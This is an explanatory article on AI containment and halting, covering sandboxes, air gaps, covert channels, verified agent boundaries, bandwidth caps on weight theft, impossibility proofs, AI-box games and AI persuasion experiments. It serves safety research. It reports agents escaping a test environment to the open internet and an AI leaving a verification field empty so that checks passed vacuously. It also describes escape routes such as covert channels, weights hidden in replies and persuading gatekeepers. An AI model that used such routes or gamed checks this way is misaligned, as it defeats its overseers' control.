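# AI containment and the authority to halt AI development

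## What containment confines and what a halt would stop

AI containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can reach, change or send out, whatever the system's aims. A company can contain a model by testing it on computers with no internet connection, or by releasing it only to a few vetted customers. Halting is blunter. It means ending a training run, shelving a release, or switching off a model that people already use.

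The United States has not settled who may order a halt, or on what evidence. These are legal and political questions, whereas whether containment holds is mostly an engineering one. Congress has enacted no general regime for stopping AI systems, as the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). However, a bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026.

### Models, weights and agents

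A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialized chips, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses.

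Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model by loading the weights, feeding in a request and computing a response. Most leading companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. The maker of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward.

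A model alone only turns input into output. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as running code or browsing, over many steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model writes a request for the forecast. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, contacts the weather service and returns the result. The model then writes a second request, to fill in the spreadsheet, and the loop continues until the task is complete or the software reaches its step limit. The model acts only through this software, and much of containment consists of deciding which requests the software will carry out. That decision matters more as tasks get longer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records substantial progress on agents that complete longer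 tasks with less human oversight.

### Environment, weights and words

Containment can apply to the environment an agent works in, to the weights, or to what the system says to people, and a safeguard for one may have no effect on the others.

The environment is everything an agent can access: files, tools, accounts and networks. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists failures that engineers fear, among them unauthorized network connections, destroyed files, irreversible payments and tampering with the systems that monitor the model. In each case the agent has to cross a boundary between its workspace and something outside, and software at that boundary can block it. The paper compares such software to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall by gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the cause. Similarly, a boundary that blocks all payments blocks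 them whether the request came from a bug, an intruder's trick or a model working against its owner.

Containing the weights means keeping the files from leaving the developer's machines. A thief might copy them, an employee might leak them, or a sufficiently capable agent might send out a copy of its own weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, quotes a definition of containment that consists largely of this kind of information security, such as extreme isolation of weight storage and programs against insider threats. The definition includes containing the agent itself only for the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. So when a company reports strong "containment", it may mean mainly that its weights are hard to steal.

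This kind of containment ends for open-weight models on the day they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users of open-weight models can also easily remove safeguards such as content filters.

Words are the hardest of the three to confine, because most of these systems are meant to talk to people. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from what their boundary can enforce. Software can check whether a message goes to a permitted address, but not whether it is honest. One remedy is to keep certain people from talking to the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines a single government-run effort to build AI that matches people in all areas. It proposes that the staff member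 responsible for pausing training should have no contact with the model while on that duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers.

An agent can get past the boundary of its environment, as agents under test at OpenAI did in July 2026 when they reached the open internet. It may then do damage on other people's computers while the model's weights remain on its developer's chips. In that case, the developer can stop the agent by shutting down those chips but cannot undo what it has already done. If the weights have been copied elsewhere, shutting down the original does not stop the other copies.

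### Four ways to contain

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Data can still cross it. As TechTarget's entry *air gap (air gapping)* explains, people copy data onto a device such as a USB drive and carry it across by hand, so the safety of the gap depends on what they carry and who they are.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program can use only what it has been given. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program of the early web that usually had no access to the file system or the network. A programmer today might give a coding agent a copy of one project folder and nothing else. AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo note in *AI Sandboxes* (2026). A system that passes its tests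 in a realistic simulator may have had no security boundary around it.

Access restriction limits who may use a model or handle its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model under another name, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

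Monitoring means watching what goes into a system, what comes out, and sometimes the reasoning in between. A company with a chatbot may use a second program to scan each reply for unsafe text before the user sees it. Unlike the other measures, monitoring confines nothing until a person or program acts on what it finds.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In October 1973 Butler Lampson, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, published a three-page paper on a version of this problem, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson pictured a customer who runs a program somebody else wrote and gives it confidential data to work on. Designers already knew how to keep such a program away from the customer's other files, but it could still pass on the data it needed for the job. A leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers at least has the answers as evidence.

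Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files or other memory that the program can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels exist for good reason but can carry more than they should. Lampson's example was the bill, in which the program can encode information because its owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but cutting it to zero takes far more drastic measures. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. One example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which another program on the same machine can observe. This channel may be very slow, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect is not zero.

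Lampson judged it quite impractical to isolate a confined program totally by forbidding it to call any other program, since this would rule out even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed a set of rules instead. Any program that a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. The customer must fix in advance everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. A customer who finds this too burdensome can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson thought the rules might be feasible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

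Much of Lampson's work on confinement carries over to AI. He treated confinement as a constraint that people impose on a running program, not a trait of the program, so containment need not depend on a system's aims. Pirch and colleagues make the connection explicit by treating the language model as an untrusted user of a computer and the software around it as the operating system that must check each request.

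Lampson's case only partly matches that of an AI agent. He worried about data getting out, but an agent can also delete, buy and break things. His program was also fixed code, which an expert could in principle read in advance. An agent's next action depends on what the model produces at that moment, so nobody can read it beforehand.

### Where a halt can bite

Training is the earliest point at which a halt can take effect. Hastings-Woodhouse describes pausing a single run as technically simple, with delays coming from the need to get permission, and suggests checkpoints before and after pre-training where a board would have to vote to continue. A halt during training prevents a more capable model from being created but leaves all earlier models in service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a temporary worldwide stop to all training above a set amount of computing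 power.

Outsiders rarely see how AI companies use their own models. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, and by 2026 they were using them across whole organizations, including to build new models and automate safety checks. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that catastrophic risks could arise during internal use or even during training. If that is right, a law that governs only release would come too late to prevent some of the dangers it was meant to address.

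Release is the most familiar point for a halt. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Blocking release keeps a model from the public but does not by itself stop the developer from using it. For an open-weight model, release is also the last point at which a halt can be fully effective.

After release, a halt means withdrawing a model from people who already depend on it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was possible because the models had never left its control. Agents are harder to halt this way because their activity is spread over models, tools, cloud services and the firms that deploy them. Perez warns that stopping this activity at one point may leave it running at another.

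A developer can halt its own work at any of these points, whereas a halt order is a binding instruction from an official or a court to stop training, running or releasing a model. Perez therefore finds the popular image of a "kill switch" misleading. A switch determines only what people can physically interrupt. The law must still specify who may use it, what evidence is needed first (the trigger), and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

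### Why the two subjects belong together

Containment is incomplete unless the system can be halted. Singh and colleagues' definition of an AI sandbox requires monitoring and intervention as well as isolation. In their example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, a safety relay trips as soon as the robot's grip exceeds the permitted force. Few of the harder cases have such a relay, so stopping the system depends on whether a person with the authority to do so believes the monitor's alarm.

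Containment also makes a system far easier to stop, because it keeps the system on known machines under one owner's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accordingly treats containment as the step that stops an incident, by cutting the system off from the infrastructure it needs. The system may still exist afterward, as long as it can no longer operate freely.

Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technical means, and Perez's study of past harms suggests that either can be missing. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element for harms such as deepfakes and fraud was mostly legal authority, and for physical harms and agents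 it was mostly the technical means. These results are rough because models did the classifying and the database depends on what people report, but the split is plausible.

The two aims can also conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project's data centers to be air-gapped for security and the president to be able to stop a training run immediately. The air gap rules out a remote off-switch, so the order would have to go through a designated person inside the project.

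### The main views

Some researchers think a well-built enclosure can work because it relies on ordinary software and hardware that people can check. Others think no enclosure would hold a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Many people who build safeguards professionally treat containment as one of several layers of protection, which is useful even though it will sometimes fail.

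People disagree just as widely about the authority to halt development. Some would leave the decision to developers, who know their systems best. Others want officials to have emergency powers in case a developer will not or cannot act. A more demanding position would keep the most powerful systems on hold until someone has shown that they are safe. Opponents of giving governments the power to halt development reply that officials would probably use it clumsily or for purposes that have little to do with safety.

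## The case that a well-built enclosure can hold

People who think containment can work often start by limiting what the system is built to do. A system that only answers questions needs no internet connection, bank account or robot arm, so its builders can leave them out. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined this design, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system, though still potentially dangerous.

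The appeal of a well-built enclosure is that it leaves only one channel to guard, which its owners can measure and narrow. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one message from about a million. A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits in ordinary storage. With so few bits, a system would struggle to charm or threaten its operators. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) judged that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but would also severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study.

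A narrow channel limits what the system can say, but people still decide how to act on its answers. If engineers ask whether a design is safe to build and the system falsely answers yes, that single bit can do harm. The method works best where people can check an answer independently before acting on it.

### What a container must do

A developer has to test a new system to find out whether it is dangerous, but a capable system may be dangerous to test. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI trained to maximize its score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip to the end. The AI would treat bugs like any other feature of the game, and one that gave it access to the computer running the game could let it score even higher, so it could leave its enclosure without any ill will toward people.

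The paper sets six requirements for a container. It must block every unintended way in or out, including radio interference and deleted files still on a disk. It must keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control, so that developers see what the system actually computed. It must support tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong. The system must be unable to remove these checks or study them in detail. Developers must also be able to rerun a test and get the same result, restore the hardware to a clean state afterward, and keep simultaneous tests from exchanging information.

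An air gap meets only part of the first requirement. It removes many channels but does not stop a system from falsifying its test results or altering the machine it runs on. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed developers could meet them all with existing techniques and a few new components.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy did not expect any single component to be flawless. They looked up the security records of the main sandboxing products and found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every one within the previous two years. The guidelines therefore call for several dissimilar barriers, one inside another, with alarms in the outer ones. If a system broke through the innermost barrier, it would set off an alarm, and developers could shut it down before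 it got through the next.

Dissimilar barriers are safer because they are less likely to share a flaw. Suppose each of three barriers has one chance in ten of failing. All three will fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same flaw causes them all to fail.

Unlike defenders of ordinary networks, developers can also choose everything the system learns from. They can withhold the manuals for its hardware, books on psychology and details of the barriers around it. The companies that build today's leading models have largely given up this advantage by training them on much of the public internet, where containment research is also published.

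The guidelines sort containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures, such as firewalls and software sandboxes, add little burden and probably would not hold a superintelligence. Medium measures, such as specialized hardware or a second team supervising in real time, slow the work noticeably. Heavy measures include limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers and putting the data center in a very inaccessible place. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject heavy measures, the ones most likely to work, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

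They agreed with skeptics that containment is no long-term solution, and wanted to use it for testing systems while researchers found other ways to make them safe. Such an enclosure only has to hold until the test ends and developers wipe the hardware, which is much easier than holding a superintelligence indefinitely.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Software barriers fail when someone finds a flaw that the builders missed, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding flaws. But whatever the builders missed, computing takes time and energy, and data cannot leave a building without some channel to carry it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Even so, the paper describes such a system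 as neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and certainly bound by some limits of physics and computation.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the US research organization RAND, want to build defenses on such limits. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In their illustration, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Each time the researchers give AIvan greater abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders add protection. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally turn to a one-time pad.

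A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, used only once. Suppose Alice shifts each letter of a five-letter word along the alphabet by its own random amount. Anyone who intercepts the result cannot tell whether the word was HELLO or NEVER, because each word has a set of shifts that would produce the intercepted letters, and all sets of shifts are equally likely. Seeing the coded text C therefore doesn't change the probability that the message is M, which is written P(M | C) = P(M). A superintelligence could do no better, since the coded text holds no information about the message except its length.

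Everyday encryption gives a weaker assurance. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. But this assumes that nobody finds a faster method than guessing, and mathematicians have not proved that no such method exists for the ciphers in common use. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of another unproved assumption, the widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain problems must take to solve. Refuting it would not by itself break a cipher, but it would be a reason not to treat other unproved assumptions as certain.

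The one-time pad also has a weakness, which lies in its use rather than its mathematics. Alice and Bob must exchange the key in secret, and Bob must eventually decode the message on some device. An AI that cannot break the code may still be able to compromise Bob's computer or Bob himself.

### A terabyte through a narrow link

Physical limits are more useful for protecting weights, because the files are so large. A 2024 post, *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits*, proposed capping the data that can leave a data center, which could slow a theft so much that the thief would have to attack the building instead. Anthropic was trying the idea by May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary caps on outgoing traffic from the secure computers that hold its weights, and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights.

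Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the only link out carries at most 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. Sending the whole file would take at least 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, however intelligent the thief is.

The figure assumes that all outgoing data passes through the capped link, so nobody can carry out a disk, and that the intruder cannot raise the cap. It also assumes that there is only one such link. If the company keeps copies at ten sites, an intruder with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days. Finally, it assumes that the intruder needs the full-size file. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the theft would then take 29 days through one link or about three days through ten.

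The cap must also leave room for the model's ordinary work. If each word or word fragment takes roughly four bytes, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second could serve about 500 users at once, with each receiving 50 fragments a second. That might suit a research laboratory, but a company with millions of customers needs far more capacity. At 100 megabytes a second, an intruder could copy out the terabyte in less than three hours. An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, much as Lampson's program hid data in its bill. Follow-up research to the 2024 post therefore looks at ways to verify the replies themselves.

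A cap on traffic does little to stop small transfers. A password, or the instructions for a harmful action on someone else's computer, can still be sent in a fraction of a second.

### Proving what the boundary will let through

Moon and Varshney try to prove which actions can get out at all, whereas a cap controls how much gets out. They work on the ordinary software that carries out an agent's requests, starting with PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building agents.

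The proof starts from a list of the actions the software accepts and a policy for them. The three rules in PocketFlow's policy let the agent read files only inside its assigned folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps.

Moon and Varshney then treat the AI as a procedure whose inner workings are left unspecified and which may return any action on the list, in any order, for any length of time. Next they prove that an idealized version of the software follows the policy whatever action arrives. Finally they prove that the idealized version matches a detailed model of the real program. Both begin in matching states, and whenever the detailed model takes a step, the idealized version can take a matching step in response to the same action. If the idealized step follows the policy, so does the detailed one. Applying this argument to each step in turn extends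 the guarantee to a run of any length.

The result is that for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the policy Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true at every step i. Here sᵢ is the state of the software before the step, aᵢ is the action the AI chose, eᵢ is the effect on the outside, and sᵢ₊₁ is the state afterward. When the software refuses an action, it records an event with no effect. A program called Dafny checks the proof and then translates the verified software into Python, the language it runs in.

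The AI's aims can affect the outside only through the actions it chooses, and the proof covers every possible choice. A more capable model might choose more cleverly among the available actions, but it cannot add new ones. The method doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will do, so it is also not limited by the well-known result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm.

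This is the best available answer to the worry that containment must weaken as AI improves. However, the guarantee weakens as the list gets broader. Many coding agents can run any command on their computer. If the list includes such an action, the guarantee covers only what the computer itself prevents. The policy can also be wrong. For example, a rule against payments above $100 would permit a thousand payments of $99 unless another rule limited the total.

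Writing the formal descriptions by hand takes a lot of work, so Moon and Varshney had AI models write them. In tests on two small agents, Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But the standard template for safety rules had no field that matched the second agent's sensitive actions. When the AI writing the description had access to the agent's code, it detected the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The proof then succeeded, because a rule about every item on an empty list is always true. The automatic quality checks also passed, even though the rule no longer applied to any action.

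The proof also assumes that the agent can affect the outside only through the verified software. A flaw in the operating system or the hardware could open another route, and the proof does not cover timing or other side channels, including the covert channels that worried Lampson. Such flaws are common. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found nearly a thousand in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each could give a program more power over its computer than it should have. The AI also drafted repairs, so the same skill can strengthen the operating system the proof depends on, if defenders install the repairs before an attacker uses the flaws.

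The proof also doesn't cover what people do. An engineer may connect a new tool without sending its requests through the verified software, or act on a persuasive but false answer. Moon and Varshney recommend running a sandbox beneath the verified software to limit damage from lower-level flaws, and using other methods against deception. Their four kinds of action are far fewer than a commercial agent needs, and whether the approach works with dozens is an open engineering question.

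### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Critics of the RAND proposal object that human attackers have already defeated several of the safeguards it relies on. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, and intruders often get around encryption by tricking the people who hold the keys. If humans can do this, the critics argue, nobody should expect the same measures to stop a superintelligence. They add that a harmful message may need very little bandwidth, and that testing and improving defenses could take years while AI advances much faster.

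Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defense to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy, and to raise the chance that somebody notices the attack. They do not claim that the defenses would be invulnerable. They apply the same reasoning to people. An AI that tries to persuade a guard may fail, and the attempt may expose it. A company can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that nobody holds all of it.

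This is a reasonable reply, but it supports some safeguards better than others. A barrier that an attacker can get past by thinking hard offers little delay against a system that thinks quickly and can run as many copies. A bandwidth cap imposes a delay in calendar time, however clever the attacker is. Extra guards add protection only if they judge independently, since an argument that persuades the first may persuade the others. The 116 days in the bandwidth example help only if someone is watching the link and is allowed to cut it.

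## The case that no enclosure holds against a superintelligence

Bandwidth caps and layered barriers slow an escape, and their supporters count on guards to act in that time. Skeptics reply that a superintelligence could get a harmful plan past any program that screens its actions, or persuade the people who read its answers to let it out, without having to break through the barriers. A mathematical proof supports the argument about screening programs, and the argument about people rests on some experiments and a point about what makes a system useful.

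### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the procedure to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input, and do the opposite. It would run forever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop at once if the prediction was "runs forever". Given its own text, the contrary program would do the reverse of whatever the procedure predicted. The procedure would then be wrong about at least one program, so no such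 procedure can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm in four steps.

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program and any input, it always finishes and says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, because otherwise it never gets as far as the harmful act.
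4. Ask the harm-checker about the new program. Its answer also tells us whether T finishes. Since T could be any program at all, the harm-checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm-checker exists.

The paper extends its argument from harm-checkers to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Checking it would then mean checking every program it might run. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act.

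That is a narrow meaning of "containment", since it requires a perfect censor that blocks everything harmful and lets everything else through. A machine sealed in a room and able only to light a green or a red lamp is contained in the ordinary sense, even if nobody has predicted anything about its program. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes a broader claim that the proof does not support.

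### What the proof leaves open

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof concerns all possible programs, whereas an engineer needs to check only the one about to run. They pointed out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. They added that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

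Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. Engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not be used against epidemics, poverty or climate change. This may be true, but it is a judgment about what solving such problems requires, and the theorem does not support it.

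Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no test works for arbitrary AI models and conclude that safety has to come from the design, using architectures that always halt after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one fixed system at one moment, and even then the check may take impossibly long. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. An operator could forbid rewrites until someone has checked the new version, but would give up some of the ability that made the system worth building, because on Gumbau Mezquita's definition open-ended self-modification is part of what makes a system general.

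Real computers are also finite, unlike Turing's idealized machines. A program on a finite machine either stops or eventually returns to an earlier state and then loops forever, so a checker could in principle run the program and wait to see which happens. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that this could take far too long. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. With only 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker cannot always take a shortcut either, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, as in Turing's argument. Any checker that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them.

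This supports the use of sandboxes. If inspecting the code in advance is no faster in the worst case than running it, an operator may as well run it behind a boundary that blocks the forbidden act when the program attempts it. Moon and Varshney's verified boundary works on the same principle.

The largest gap in the impossibility argument is that a container may refuse whatever it cannot verify. Let P be all the harmless programs, O the ones a gatekeeper is obliged to allow, and A the ones it does allow. A good gatekeeper needs

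O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it allows everything it must and nothing harmful. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper which always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set A between the two has a membership test that always finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues in effect require O = P, so that every harmless program has to get through, and for that case no such test exists. With a shorter list of obligations one often does. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of an operating system, already works this way: it admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, and turns the rest away.

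The drawback is that some harmless programs never run. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test one even number after another and do something forbidden if it found an exception. The program is harmless if the conjecture is true, but as of November 2026 nobody had proved the conjecture. A gatekeeper can refuse this program and lose very little.

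How many harmless programs a gatekeeper would have to refuse depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest, watching the first 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe programs, while watching 128 steps missed none. But programs written to defeat a particular checker fooled every checker that didn't run them for the full time allowed. A hostile superintelligence would presumably write programs of this kind, so its gatekeeper would have to refuse a great deal. Crude rules also refuse a larger share of harmless systems as systems grow. In a complete survey of very small machines, the simplest safe rule admitted 72 percent of the harmless ones with three states, but only 47 percent of those with five.

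These theorems all treat harm as a specified event, such as a forbidden instruction, that a program either carries out or does not. A gatekeeper can block a payment, but it has much more difficulty screening a paragraph of advice or a drug design that a laboratory will synthesize next month. A person makes the last check on such output, and the skeptics' other arguments are stronger in those cases.

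### A system that leaks nothing is no use

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out. People would watch the systems there, perhaps through many generations of improvement, and connect them to the real world only if they proved benign. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity and argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful only if it has some effect on us, and even observing it lets information out.

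The builders of such a world could also open it, and Chalmers thought a system that could talk to them would find reasons to give them for doing so. It could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming days. A system far beyond human intelligence could use human psychology to work out which messages were likely to get it released. It might not even need a conversation, because if it had read human writing, it could model its observers and behave in whatever way would make them let it out.

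Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. He thought the builders should not talk to the system or give it information about themselves, and should leave as few clues as possible that its world had a designer. He still thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

The first half of the argument, that every useful container has a channel, is hard to dispute. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise argue that a superintelligence in a perfectly shielded cage would benefit nobody. But some channels may be too narrow to escape through. Suppose a system produces only mathematical proofs, a small trusted program checks them, and the staff see only the word "valid" beside a theorem they chose themselves. Mathematicians would find this very useful, and the system would have almost no opportunity to manipulate anyone. Few of the things people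 want from a superintelligence can be checked this way, though. People would have to read, discuss and believe a plan to end poverty, and a channel that can carry such a plan can also carry manipulation.

Chalmers was pessimistic about boxing systems far above the human level, but he expected boxes to work better on early systems, which people could study for a while without giving them control over anything. He also thought that putting an AI in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving it a robot body.

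### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested whether he could use text alone to persuade someone determined to keep an AI contained to release it. He played the AI against people who thought they could not be persuaded. The two players talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the other player, the gatekeeper, a small sum if the gatekeeper had not agreed to let the AI out by the end. Nathan Russell let it out in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July, with $20 at stake.

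Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must knowingly choose to release the AI, so a release obtained by a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks to test a cure for cancer that the AI has offered, the AI player decides the result. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

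He later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. All he has disclosed about his method is that it involved no special trick. Other people have since played the game. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and another player described a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

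The games are weak evidence about real guards, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Few games have been played, the players volunteered, and without transcripts nobody can judge whether the winning arguments would work on someone else. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $10 and some pride, and knows that no AI exists on the other end. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of three when the stakes were high. That is what one would expect if people resist harder when it matters, though five games cannot establish it. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half and finds this surprising, arguing that the world would look different if a few hours of talk could so easily wear down a firm refusal.

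The AI-box experiments are still some evidence against the claim that no words could persuade a person to open the box. Some people had said they could not imagine any that would persuade them, and then an ordinary human found some. A superintelligence would presumably do better, and it would not need to succeed half the time. If each conversation carried a 1 percent chance of release, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

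The rules also give the gatekeeper sole power to open the box. A laboratory can instead, for instance, ensure that whoever talks to the system cannot release it. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, but said he had no time to run such a complicated test himself.

### Persuasion under controlled conditions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence about AI and persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

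The human persuaders included the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the neutral chat, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament players, 6.9 for the canvassers, and 4.7 for ordinary recruits. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

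Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and still lost. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

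The reason seems to be the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasion very well. Accuracy mattered much less, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

This finding is useful for containment because it means that limiting the channel also limits persuasion. A laboratory could cap the length and pace of what its staff read, though this would be somewhat inconvenient. It is less clear whether the cap would hold back a superintelligence, because the models in the study persuaded people through the volume of text they produced, and a more capable system might need fewer words.

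In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

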